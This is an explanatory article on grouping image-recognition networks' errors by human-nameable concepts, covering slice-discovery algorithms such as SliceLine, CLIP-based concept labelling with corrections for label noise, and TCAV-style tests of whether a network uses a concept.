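# Grouping the errors of vision networks by human-understandable concepts, using visual analytics

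## What it means to group a network's errors by concept

Concept-based error analysis is a way to find where an image-recognition network fails and describe those failures in ordinary words. Analysts look through the images the network got wrong for properties that people can name, such as snow, a hat or a chest drain, and group the errors by those properties. They do much of this in interactive displays because there are too many images to examine one by one and deciding what a group has in common still takes human judgement. The result is a sentence such as "the network misses stop signs in snow", which an engineer can check and act on.

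Average accuracy can hide failures of this kind. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a publicly available vision transformer (a common type of image network) recognised the class "person" in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces. It was right on 94.44% of them, but wrong on 69% of the 2,947 photographs of women wearing hats. Those photographs make up about 1.5% of the collection but account for roughly 18% of the errors.

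Someone scrolling through the list of errors, which has more than 11,000 photographs, would notice hats, but also young people and faces without glasses. To find out which of these matters, one has to count how often each appears among the correct answers too. That requires labels for every photograph in the collection, recording, for example, whether it shows a hat.

Even then, the hat is only a possible cause of the errors. One of the network's most frequent wrong answers was "artifact", and Gannamaneni and colleagues think the network probably treated the hat as the main object. But the training labels also overlap. A photograph of a person holding something can fall under "artifact" or "person", and "pompadour", a hairstyle, is at the same level of the label hierarchy as "person". If the label scheme causes the errors, collecting more photographs of hats may not help.

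### Terms

The *model under test* is the trained network whose errors the analyst is studying, here the vision transformer. A *concept* is a property of an image that a person can name, such as "wearing a hat". A *concept label* records whether a concept is present in an image. CelebA has 40 of these labels per photograph, but most collections have far fewer. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard approach in medical imaging is to divide the data by the information in patient records, which leaves out anything in the image that nobody wrote down.

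An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an image. Similar images have similar embeddings, so the embeddings of two straw hat photographs are much closer to each other than to that of a traffic light. Image classifiers compute embeddings before predicting a label, so the embeddings can come from the model being tested.

*CLIP*, the model from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), places images and texts in one embedding space. Its developers trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) gives the procedure. A batch of N images and N texts allows N × N pairings, and training pushes the similarity of the N true pairs up and that of the other N² − N down. The measure is cosine similarity,

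cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An analyst can score a photograph against "a person wearing a hat" and "a person without a hat" and keep the better match as a concept label, with no further training. The label may of course be wrong.

An *attribution* is a score for how much a part of the image, or a concept, contributed to a prediction. The simplest kind is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which software can draw over the image as a heatmap. Görge, Haedecke and Mock (2023), in *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance*, used a more elaborate method to make heatmaps for a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In one scan, the heatmap fell inside the box that marked an epidural bleed, but the network classified the bleed as subdural, a neighbouring type,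 and the heatmap didn't show why. The network flagged a subdural bleed in 11 of the 13 epidural cases and an epidural bleed in one.

Standard attribution heatmaps also highlight only features that are present in the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks can use the absence of a concept as evidence. For example, the absence of another breed's snout can be evidence for an Irish setter.

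*Visual analytics* is "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". Haedecke, Mock and Akila (2022) quote this definition in *ScrutinAI*, then use linked displays to filter a detector's misses down to 40 unobstructed pedestrians in the highest safety category. All but four of these pedestrians stood at the edge of the frame.

### When a set of images counts as an error slice

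Let D be the set of test images, and let eᵢ be 1 if the model under test gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate of any subset S is the mean of these values:

err(S) = (1/|S|) Σ eᵢ, summed over the images i in S.

The performance gap is the average accuracy on D minus the accuracy on S, which comes to the same thing as

gap(S) = err(S) − err(D).

For women in hats the gap is 0.69 − 0.056, or about 63 percentage points. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) say in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that a model underperforms on a group when the gap exceeds a threshold τ chosen by the analyst, such as 0.2 (20 percentage points). They restrict D to images of one true class, so stop signs in snow are compared only with other stop signs. For object detection, the unit is a single object rather than an image, and eᵢ is set by applying a cut-off to the overlap between the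 predicted and true regions.

The definition so far allows a useless answer. If S is the set of all errors, then err(S) = 1 and the gap equals the model's accuracy (94.44 points on CelebA), which is the largest gap any subset can have. A few errors drawn at random give the same gap. Johnson and colleagues used such random samples as the baseline in a study of slice discovery methods, the algorithms that propose error slices, because a practitioner without such a method would look through unsorted errors.

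The second requirement for an error slice is coherence, which means that its images should share one description. If a set is defined only as the images a model gets wrong, one has to run the model on a new photograph to decide whether it belongs. Anybody can apply a description such as "women wearing hats" before the model processes the photograph. The description therefore gives a prediction that can turn out false, and an engineer can use it to decide which images to collect. A coherent set must also have a performance gap to count as an error slice, since otherwise it is only a category.

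Coherence is harder to define than the performance gap, and methods differ most in how they try to ensure it. Some define a slice by a rule over concept labels, such as hat = true and gender = female. The rule also serves as a description of the slice, but the search can only find weaknesses that involve the listed concepts. Others require a slice's images to lie close together in an embedding space. This can reveal weaknesses that involve unlisted concepts, but a person then has to work out what the images have in common.

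A yes-or-no rule for group membership is also a simplification, since a scene can be more or less snowy. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead scores how strongly each image or object fits the description, and counts a weakness as systematic if the error rises consistently with that score.

### Present, used, or to blame

A slice's description does not necessarily explain the network's errors. The concepts present in the failing images, the concepts the network used and the concepts that caused the failure need not be the same.

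Suppose a network sorts photographs of birds into "duck" and "goose". It starts from a score of 1, adds 3 if there is grass, subtracts 3 if the bird has a short neck, and outputs "goose" when the total is above zero. Suppose it is given 100 photographs of short-necked ducks, half on park lawns and half on water. A duck on water scores −2, so the network correctly labels it "duck". A duck on grass scores 1, so the network labels it "goose". Parks have people in them, so most of the mislabelled photographs also show a person.

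| Concept | In the 50 failing photographs | In the 50 correct ones | Effect on the "goose" score | Output for a failing duck once the concept is gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 45 | 5 | 0 | goose |
| Grass | 50 | 0 | +3 | duck |
| Short neck | 50 | 50 | −3 | goose |

Only the grass pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Counting concepts points instead to "person", which the network doesn't use. Counting also rules out "short neck" because every duck has one, although the network relies heavily on necks and they pushed it towards the right answer. Grass is what *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls a contrastive explanation, a set of concepts, none of them superfluous, whose change is enough to change the prediction.

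The network may rely so heavily on grass because its training photographs showed geese on lawns and ducks on ponds. In that case it learned a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but does not define the class. Adding more photographs of ducks on lawns might fix this, but cropping out the people would not help.

Real networks have no scoring rule that one can simply read off. Presence takes concept labels and counting. Use takes an intervention: change the concept, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output moves. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

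E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)],

where E is an average over images and "do" means that somebody sets the concept, as opposed to selecting images that happen to have it. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Flipping a bar's colour left the prediction unchanged, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a widely used score for a concept's importance to a class, came out at 1.0 for colour, its highest possible value. Photographs are much harder to edit than coloured bars, and a clumsy edit can disturb the network in its own right, a risk that also applies to the blurring of image regions in *VisionLogic* (2025).

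Finding a concept inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, on 432 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). Both models answered "no" for every X-ray. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, could recover the diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weak internal representation and partly to suppression at the output.

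Pneumothorax also provides a real example of the difference between describing a performance gap and causing it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), a radiologist looked through a network's errors and noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain are untreated, and their lives are at risk.

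Other researchers had found that such networks perform differently on men and women, and that balancing the training data by sex did not close the gap. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced most of the gap to the drains. In CheXpert, a large X-ray collection, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, against 14.7% of the women, and the network was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, regardless of the patient's sex or true diagnosis. When the researchers equalised the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, the difference in AUC went from significant (p < 0.001) to not significant (p > 0.1). Some gap may remain, and the best and worst slices also differed in accompanying diseases, which the researchers did not investigate. Still, grouping the errors by sex described the gap correctly but would have been a poor guide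 to fixing it.

### The steps, and where they came from

The work has six steps. Analysts label the images with concepts, attribute predictions to concepts or image regions, group the errors, inspect the groups and state a hypothesis, test it on more images, and repair the data or the model. They often repeat these steps.

Concept-based explanation, one of two lines of research behind this approach, grew out of attempts to see inside networks. In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) report that a method for projecting learned features back onto pixels helped popularise visualisation in computer vision, and that many later techniques produced static heatmaps. In 2018, TCAV explained networks through named concepts rather than pixels, and Goyal and colleagues added the causal test a year later. Concept bottleneck models, which followed in 2020, first predict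 concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone.

Slice discovery began from the concern that a network's average performance can hide groups of images on which it does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding these groups: labelling every subtype in advance, having an expert review the errors, and clustering. Their clustering was crude, but on chest X-rays it separated a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images had drains from a low-error cluster in which 84% did. It separated very little on a set of bone and joint X-rays. Later methods such as Domino (2022) cluster images in CLIP's embedding space, so they can attach a text description to each group. Interactive tools developed alongside these methods. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) reviewed 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 on using visualisation to understand, diagnose and refine models in *Visual Analytics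 For Machine Learning*.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) combine the two lines of work in *CB-SLICE*, which groups the errors of a concept bottleneck model by the concepts that it mispredicted. They object that earlier slice discovery methods use a second model, such as CLIP, to describe a slice, and that this description may not correspond to anything the failing network computed.

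## Labelling images with concepts and searching for combinations that fail

Analysts can find error slices that come with a description by listing concepts, labelling each test image according to which concepts it shows, and computing the model's error rate for every combination of labels. Few image collections come with as many labels as CelebA, so the analyst usually has to choose the concepts and find a person or a program to label the images.

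### Choosing the concepts

For a safety-critical system, the list of concepts usually starts from the operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions the system is meant to work in. The ODD of a driverless car includes weather, lighting and the kinds of people the car will meet. According to Gannamaneni and colleagues, standards and guidance on AI in cars, aircraft and trains, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, mostly rely on ODDs when they call for complete test data.

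The paper's own list of concepts for pedestrians comes from a published ontology for automated driving, a structured catalogue of road users and their properties. The list includes gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, occlusion (whether something hides part of the person) and size. For pictures taken from trains, it also includes "construction worker", because several pictures show people working near the tracks.

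Letting safety and domain experts choose the concepts is useful because an error slice described in terms of the operational design domain (ODD) can be used directly in the argument that a system is safe. Haedecke and colleagues also leave the definition of concepts to domain experts. But experts list what they expect to matter, and a network can fail for reasons nobody expected. The ontology that Gannamaneni and colleagues used also doesn't yet cover every safety-relevant property.

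Language models can suggest attributes that the experts leave out. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu) used ChatGPT to list attributes for a described task, for example "attributes to describe human appearance" for a network that detects lipstick. The suggestions were mostly about the main object. For *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) interviewed engineers and then asked GPT for attributes of the main object, the background, and the whole image, such as sharpness. They also showed GPT pairs of images from the collection and asked how they differed, and asked which features might make two similar classes hard to tell apart.

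One of the resulting attributes was whether the picture contains a man-made object, which a wildlife expert would probably not have listed for bears. BLIP, a public vision-language model, tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contains something like a zoo fence.

Someone still has to review the suggestions, because a badly built vocabulary makes failures harder to find. HiBug's values for "age" included "young", "teens" and "12", and its values for "skin tone" mixed colours with races. Similar photographs then end up in different groups, which can split a real weakness into groups too small to notice. The values of a concept should be mutually exclusive and about equally specific. It is sensible for the experts to specify the concepts that the safety argument needs and to treat anything a language model adds as a suggestion.

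### Where the labels come from

| Source of labels | Cost | Typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | Highest, and grows with every image and concept | Annotators disagree, or guess when an object is small or blurred |
| Simulator records | Almost nothing per label once the simulated scenes exist | The record describes the scene, including things the camera can barely see |
| CLIP | Low, plus a small sample checked by hand | Confuses subtle concepts, does worse on poor images, and produces many false positives for rare concepts |
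| Larger vision-language models | About 6 seconds per image for all concepts together | Occasional wrong labels, and overlapping values if the model also wrote the vocabulary |

Gannamaneni and colleagues treat human labels as the reference, though annotators need written guidelines to label consistently. Annotators also can't reliably label what the image doesn't show, such as the age of a distant pedestrian who takes up a few dozen pixels.

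A simulator avoids the guessing, since the program that draws a pedestrian already stores the age, the clothes and the position of the sun. The synthetic driving data in ScrutinAI also include an identifier for each type of pedestrian and a count of visible pixels. But correct labels can still be misleading. The data put some pedestrians in the highest safety category although they were almost invisible, mostly because the edge of the image cut them off. Haedecke and colleagues concluded that this made the evaluation of the detector unfair, and reported it to the people responsible for the data. A weakness found on synthetic images also may not carry over to real ones.

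CLIP can label real photographs with little effort. Analysts often score an image against several phrases for each value, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and combine them. In the supplement to *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (2023), Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues compared two ways of combining them. They found that CLIP labels gender, age and skin colour well on portraits but does worse on pedestrians in street scenes, where people are poorly lit, partly hidden or in awkward poses.

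A label's *precision* is the share of images with the label that have the concept, and its *recall* is the share of images with the concept that received the label. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated both for pedestrians by checking 60 images per label by hand. In the Cityscapes street scenes, "adult" had a precision of 0.99 and "young" only 0.56. "Bright clothing" had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.23, so CLIP missed more than three quarters of the people in bright clothes.

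Rare concepts are particularly hard to label accurately. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a hat, and a labeller is right on 99% of the images with hats and 99% of those without. It finds 99 of the hats but also marks 99 hatless images, so half of its hat labels are wrong. In CelebA, CLIP marked 7,393 photographs as women in hats when there are only 2,947, so at most 40% of those labels can be right.

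In *HiBug2*, GPT-4V, a larger vision-language model, labels each image for all concepts in one query, and a program then checks that every answer is on the list of allowed values. With 50 queries running at once, labelling 10,000 images takes around half an hour. Chen and colleagues concede that some labels will be wrong but argue that a few misplaced images don't change a slice's average. That is true if the misplaced images are few relative to the size of the slice. But if few images belong in a slice, even a very accurate labeller can put as many wrong images in it as right ones.

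Some evidence suggests that machine-made labels are often good enough to locate a fault. HiBug uses BLIP both to collect possible attribute values and to label the images. Its developers tested it on dcbench, a benchmark of image classifiers with known faults. In 457 cases, the predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with an irrelevant feature such as gender. HiBug identified the right attribute in 84.9% of these cases and the exact value, or a synonym, in 72.6%. At a threshold of 0.8, which left 352 cases, the figures fell to 77.8% and 64.2%.

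### Searching the combinations

Labelled images form a table with a row for each image, a column for each concept and a column for the error eᵢ. Database researchers had already developed ways to search such tables for the groups on which a model, such as one that predicts income from census records, does badly.

The number of groups grows quickly as concepts are combined. Nine yes-or-no concepts define 9 × 2 = 18 groups on their own. The 36 possible pairs of concepts each have four combinations of values, which adds 144 groups for a total of 162. Combinations of three concepts add 672, and combinations of all sizes give 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 groups, which a computer can handle easily. With 72 yes-or-no concepts, though, combinations of three alone give 477,120 groups.

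Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called SliceFinder that compares each slice S with the rest of the data, S′. It uses the effect size

φ = √2 × (loss(S) − loss(S′)) / √(σ²(S) + σ²(S′)),

where loss is the model's average loss (with yes-or-no errors, its error rate) and σ² is the variance of the individual losses. A value of 1 means that the two groups differ by one standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 is already large. SliceFinder also applies Welch's t-test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would produce when the groups differ in size and variance.

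SliceFinder starts with slices defined by single concepts. It sets aside those whose effect size is below a threshold the analyst chooses, tests the rest for significance from largest to smallest, and adds those that pass to a list of results. It then adds one more condition to each slice not on the list, skips any combination that lies inside a listed slice, and repeats the procedure until the list is long enough. The resulting slices are large and have short descriptions.

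A slice that SliceFinder reports can contain a worse one that it misses. Among CelebA's hat wearers who are not bald, which must be nearly all of them, the true error rate is 0.44, compared with about 0.04 for everyone else, so the effect size is roughly 1.1. SliceFinder would report "hat" without searching within that slice, so the analyst would not learn that women in hats have an error rate of 0.69.

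Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raise this objection and rank all slices by one score instead:

score(S) = α × (err(S)/err(D) − 1) − (1 − α) × (|D|/|S| − 1).

The first term raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small slice. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two, and the whole collection D always scores 0. For women in hats, the error rate is 12.4 times the average and the collection is 68.7 times the size of the slice. With α = 0.95, the value Gannamaneni and colleagues use, the score is 0.95 × 11.4 − 0.05 × 67.7, or about 7.4. Hat wearers who are not bald score about 5.6, so the narrower slice, women in hats, now ranks higher.

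Rearranging the formula shows that a slice can score above zero only if its share of all the errors is more than (1 − α)/α, plus a small amount that depends on its size. This minimum share is about 5% when α = 0.95 and rises to 100% when α = 0.5, so that no slice can qualify. SliceLine also ignores slices below a minimum size, often 1% of the data, which would be 2,026 photographs in CelebA. Women in hats account for 18% of the errors and are well above both limits. A rare but dangerous failure may not be, and an analyst looking for one has to raise α and lower the minimum size.

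SliceLine avoids checking most combinations by *pruning*, which means discarding a slice together with every slice inside it. Adding a condition can only remove images, so if "snow" has too few images, "snow and night" does too. The error rate can rise as images are removed, but the number of errors cannot, which lets SliceLine calculate an upper limit on the score of any slice inside the current one. Suppose a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, and 20 of them are on images with rain. No slice within "rain" can have more than 4% of the errors, so with α = 0.95 none of them can score above zero, and SliceLine can discard them all. Once it has found some good slices, it also prunes any slice whose upper limit is below the lowest of their scores.

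Even so, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on some datasets, where many columns overlap so strongly that slices stay large no matter how many conditions are added, and little can be pruned. On a census table of 32,561 people, the search finished without such a limit after 12 of 14 levels. Sliceline, a Python package for the method, stops at four conditions by default.

Keeping the depth low has other advantages. If each condition halves the data, three conditions leave only 125 of a thousand images. Long descriptions are also harder to act on, and every extra concept adds its own labelling errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues stop at two conditions.

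HiBug2 shows that a deeper search with permissive limits can return more failing slices than there are images. It keeps every slice with at least 10 images and builds larger combinations of concepts only from smaller ones it has kept, which made the search for combinations of four about 510 times as fast as brute force. Chen and colleagues then looked for combinations of three on which performance was at least 0.2 below average. For the smallest of four networks that locate people's joints, they found 11,357 such slices in a test set of 7,057 images.

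Because there are more slices than images, most of the slices cannot be separate faults. Chen and colleagues tested this on a classifier that confused white teddy bears with polar bears. After they retrained it on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that slice rose from 0.500 to 0.875. Accuracy rose slightly on slices that shared one of the two properties, from 0.840 to 0.862, but fell on the remaining slices, from 0.829 to 0.791. A long list of slices therefore needs grouping before repairs begin. Some slices will also appear by chance because they contain few images, and these need separate tests.

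### Correcting for wrong labels

Wrong labels usually make a weakness look milder than it is. If 40% of the photographs in the "hat" group show no hat, and the network does well on those, they lower the group's error rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues work out how to correct for this.

Let S mean that an image has the concept and C that it received the label. The precision of the positive label, p, is the share of labelled images that have the concept, and the precision of the negative label, q, is the share of unlabelled images that lack it. The analyst wants to know the error rate on images with the concept, p(e|S), but can observe only the error rates on images with the label, p(e|C), and without it, p(e|not C).

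Each observed rate is a mixture of the two true ones:

p(e|C) = p × p(e|S) + (1 − p) × p(e|not S)

p(e|not C) = (1 − q) × p(e|S) + q × p(e|not S).

These equations assume independence: on images that have the concept, the model under test fails equally often whether the labeller was right or wrong, and the same goes for images without it. There are two equations and two unknowns. Multiply the upper one by q and the lower one by (1 − p), subtract, and p(e|not S) drops out. What remains on the right is p(e|S) times pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q − 1. So

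p(e|S) = [p(e|C) × q + p(e|not C) × (p − 1)] / (p + q − 1).

In an invented example, a labeller marks hats with p = 0.60 and q = 0.95, and the network's error rate is 0.33 on photographs with the hat label and 0.04 on the others. The corrected error rate for photographs with hats is (0.33 × 0.95 − 0.04 × 0.40) / 0.55, or about 0.54. The same method gives about 0.01 for photographs without hats. In general, the true difference between the groups is the observed difference divided by p + q − 1, which in this example is 0.29 / 0.55, or about 0.53.

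The formula fails when p + q is close to 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the concept is as common among images with the label as among those without it, so the label carries no information and the formula divides zero by zero. Near 1, the formula magnifies small chance variations. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard slices whose denominator is close to zero.

Uncertainty about p and q also makes the corrected error uncertain. A precision near 0.6, estimated from 60 hand-checked images, has a standard deviation of about 0.06. In the invented case, the corrected error would be 0.60 if p were 0.54 and 0.49 if p were 0.66.

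A less visible problem arises when the labeller and the network stumble over the same images. Suppose some photographs show elaborate hairdos or scarves that CLIP takes for hats and that also confuse the network. Say the network's true error rate is 0.45 on hats and 0.15 on these lookalikes. With p = 0.60, the observed rate is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.33, the same as before, and the formula again returns 0.54. It has blamed the hats for errors on the lookalikes. The complete equation adds two terms to repair this,

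δ(S) × [pq/(p + q − 1) − r] + δ(not S) × (p − 1)q/(p + q − 1),

where r is the recall of the label, δ(S) is the network's error rate on wrongly labelled images with the concept minus its rate on correctly labelled ones, and δ(not S) is the same difference for images without the concept. To measure the δ values, people would have to check a great many images, so Gannamaneni and colleagues leave these terms out in practice.

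Two concepts together give four groups, such as hat and female or no hat and male, and four equations. Checking 60 images for each of 144 pairs would be slow, so the method multiplies the precisions of the single labels instead. This assumes that mistakes about hats are unrelated to mistakes about gender. It also multiplies the denominators, so a pair of mediocre labels magnifies errors much more than either label alone.

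Their procedure runs SliceLine once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones. It then merges the two lists of slices and removes duplicates and invalid slices.

### How well the correction works

The first test used a synthetic table of 200,000 rows, with columns for nine yes-or-no concepts, a noisy copy of each to imitate CLIP's labels, and a column of errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues planted weaknesses in the error column and set the precision of the noisy labels above 80%, between 40% and 70%, or between 10% and 40%. They ran each setting 100 times. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were truly weak.

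With good labels, the procedure found nearly the same slices as a search with perfect labels. With worse labels, the observed error rates moved closer together and the uncorrected search missed many weak slices. At the lowest label quality, it found only the few with the strongest signal. The merged list recovered most of the missed slices, along with some false ones. The corrected rates were either close to the truth or too high. But the label noise in this table is unrelated to the errors, so the independence assumption holds by construction. The test shows that the algebra and the search work, but not how often real images satisfy the assumption.

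CelebA is a harder test because the labeller is CLIP and the errors come from a real network, the vision transformer that often fails on women in hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose nine concepts: gender, age, pale skin, beard, goatee, baldness, hat, glasses and smiling. They used CLIP to label the images with these concepts and CelebA's own labels as the ground truth. The top seven slices on the merged list all involve hats.

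| Hat wearers who are also | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| without a beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| without glasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| without a goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The six slices that are actually worst are all among these seven. On average, the observed rates in the table are off by 16 percentage points and the corrected rates by 10, but the correction overshoots in six of the seven rows. For hat wearers without a beard, the corrected rate is as far above the truth as the observed rate was below it. For hat wearers who are not smiling, the corrected rate is further from the truth than the observed one. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that in safety work it is better to overestimate an error than to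 underestimate it. That seems right for deciding whether to investigate a slice, but less so for deciding which slice to fix first.

The merged list wrongly ranks hat wearers without a beard first and women in hats third, even though women in hats are the worst group. The two slices overlap heavily. If none of the women counts as bearded, they make up almost half of the beardless hat wearers, and the error rate for the beardless men is only about 0.35, so the missing beard is largely a stand-in for gender.

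The correction did remove one spurious slice, people with hats and pale skin, which ranked first without it. CLIP is poor at telling pale skin from other skin, so the denominator for that label was close to zero and the procedure discarded the slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three methods that group errors by embedding, whose top slices overlapped little with the true ones.

### Pedestrians

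Driving datasets have no complete concept labels to check against, so results on them are harder to judge. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a detector on BDD100k, a set of American driving scenes, and two segmentation networks, one on Cityscapes and one on RailSem19, which shows views from trains. They cut out each pedestrian so that CLIP would label the person and not the street. They also left out small pedestrians, who are mostly far away, because neither CLIP nor people can label them well. Size also affects detection so strongly that small pedestrians would otherwise have filled the list of failures. The results therefore don't cover small pedestrians.

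On Cityscapes, the network's average error rate was about 1.5%. The corrected rate was 5.9% for people whom CLIP labelled as dark-skinned, and 10.5% for the adults among them. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that many of the scenes are rather grey. The "dark skin" label had a precision of 0.55 and the "white" label 0.95, so the correction divides the observed difference by 0.50, which doubles it. The finding is plausible and serious enough to check with human labels.

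The BDD100k result is much less reliable. The worst slice was people who are partly hidden and not blurry, with a corrected error rate of 22% against an average of about 6%. Occlusion is a plausible cause, and its labels came with the dataset. But all of the top five slices include "not blurry", even though one would expect sharp pedestrians to be easier to detect. CLIP's precision was 0.48 for "not blurry" and 0.71 for "blurry". The correction's denominator is therefore 0.19, which multiplies any observed difference by more than five, and the sampling uncertainty in the two precisions is nearly half as large as that denominator.

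On RailSem19 the average error rate was 64%, and the worst slice, young people with dark skin, had a corrected rate of exactly 100%. The performance loss reported for this slice fits the average only if the formula returned about 110% and the result was then capped. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so at least one of the assumptions or estimated precisions must be wrong. The denominators for age and skin colour are 0.39 and 0.45, and their product is below 0.18. The 87% rate for young people as a group is more credible because it uses only the age labels.

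### Weaknesses outside the vocabulary

The main limit of the approach is that it can only search for groups defined by the listed concepts. In CelebA, hat wearers account for about 38% of the network's errors, so most errors fall outside the slices at the top of the list. Given the overlapping training labels, some of these errors may be on images of people holding something, but "holding an object" is not among the nine concepts. The search cannot return that group, however long it runs, though it may return a listed concept that occurs with it.

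A second gap is that the test images may not contain the combinations that matter. To predict other weak combinations, HiBug2 takes an error slice and replaces one value with the most similar one according to CLIP's text embeddings. On the predicted slices, average performance was 7.6% below overall performance for a bear classifier, 34.5% below for a network that locates joints, and 64.6% below for a detector of cars and pedestrians. The predictions can include combinations missing from the test images, but they still use only the listed concepts.

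False alarms are the hardest errors to describe with concepts. A list of pedestrian properties is enough to describe the pedestrians a detector misses, but describing what it mistakes for a pedestrian would require a vocabulary that includes most of the other objects, and parts of objects, that can appear in a street. Gannamaneni and colleagues restrict their search to missed detections for this reason.

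## Measuring whether a prediction depends on a concept

A search over concept labels finds properties that failing images share, but the network may not use those properties, as with the people in the duck photographs.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a network that made little use of a concept even though it was present in every training image of a class. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that every cab had the word "cab" below it, and trained the network on them. For three more networks, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. Then they tested all four networks on pictures without captions. The results suggested that every network recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even the one that had always seen the right caption. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption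 and others on the picture. Counting captions could not have revealed this difference between the classes, because every cab and every cucumber in the first training set had the right caption.

A person's age is harder to remove from a photograph than a caption is, so the methods in this section mostly work on the network's *activations* (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) rather than on the image.

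### TCAV

Kim and colleagues' method is called *testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV. To test whether a network's prediction of "zebra" depends on the concept "striped", the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. For one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The *concept activation vector* v is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

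The next step is to work out how the zebra score would change if an image's activations moved slightly in that direction. If f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

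Suppose the layer has two units. The striped photographs have activations scattered evenly around (5, 4) and the random ones around (1, 1). The boundary is perpendicular to the line between these centres, so the concept vector points along (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Let the zebra score be 3a₁ − a₂²/2, where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. Its gradient is (3, −a₂), and the dot product with the concept vector is S = 3 × 0.8 − a₂ × 0.6.

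| Zebra photograph | Activations | Gradient | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (7, 1) | (3, −1) | 1.8 |
| B | (5, 2) | (3, −2) | 1.2 |
| C | (6, 3) | (3, −3) | 0.6 |
| D | (4, 3) | (3, −3) | 0.6 |
| E | (5, 5) | (3, −5) | −0.6 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the derivatives' signs, so it would be the same if the four were a thousand times smaller. A concept can therefore score 1.0 even if its influence is too small to change any prediction.

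A single score can also be meaningless, because any two sets of photographs give a boundary, and hence a vector. In the example, the arbitrary direction (0, −1) scores 1.0 and its opposite scores 0. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Another version of the test compares the scores with those of random vectors. In GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer, but the result did not pass the t-test.

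The test is easy to pass with so many runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is already significant. Passing also doesn't show that another analyst's photographs would give a similar vector, because all the runs use the same striped photographs.

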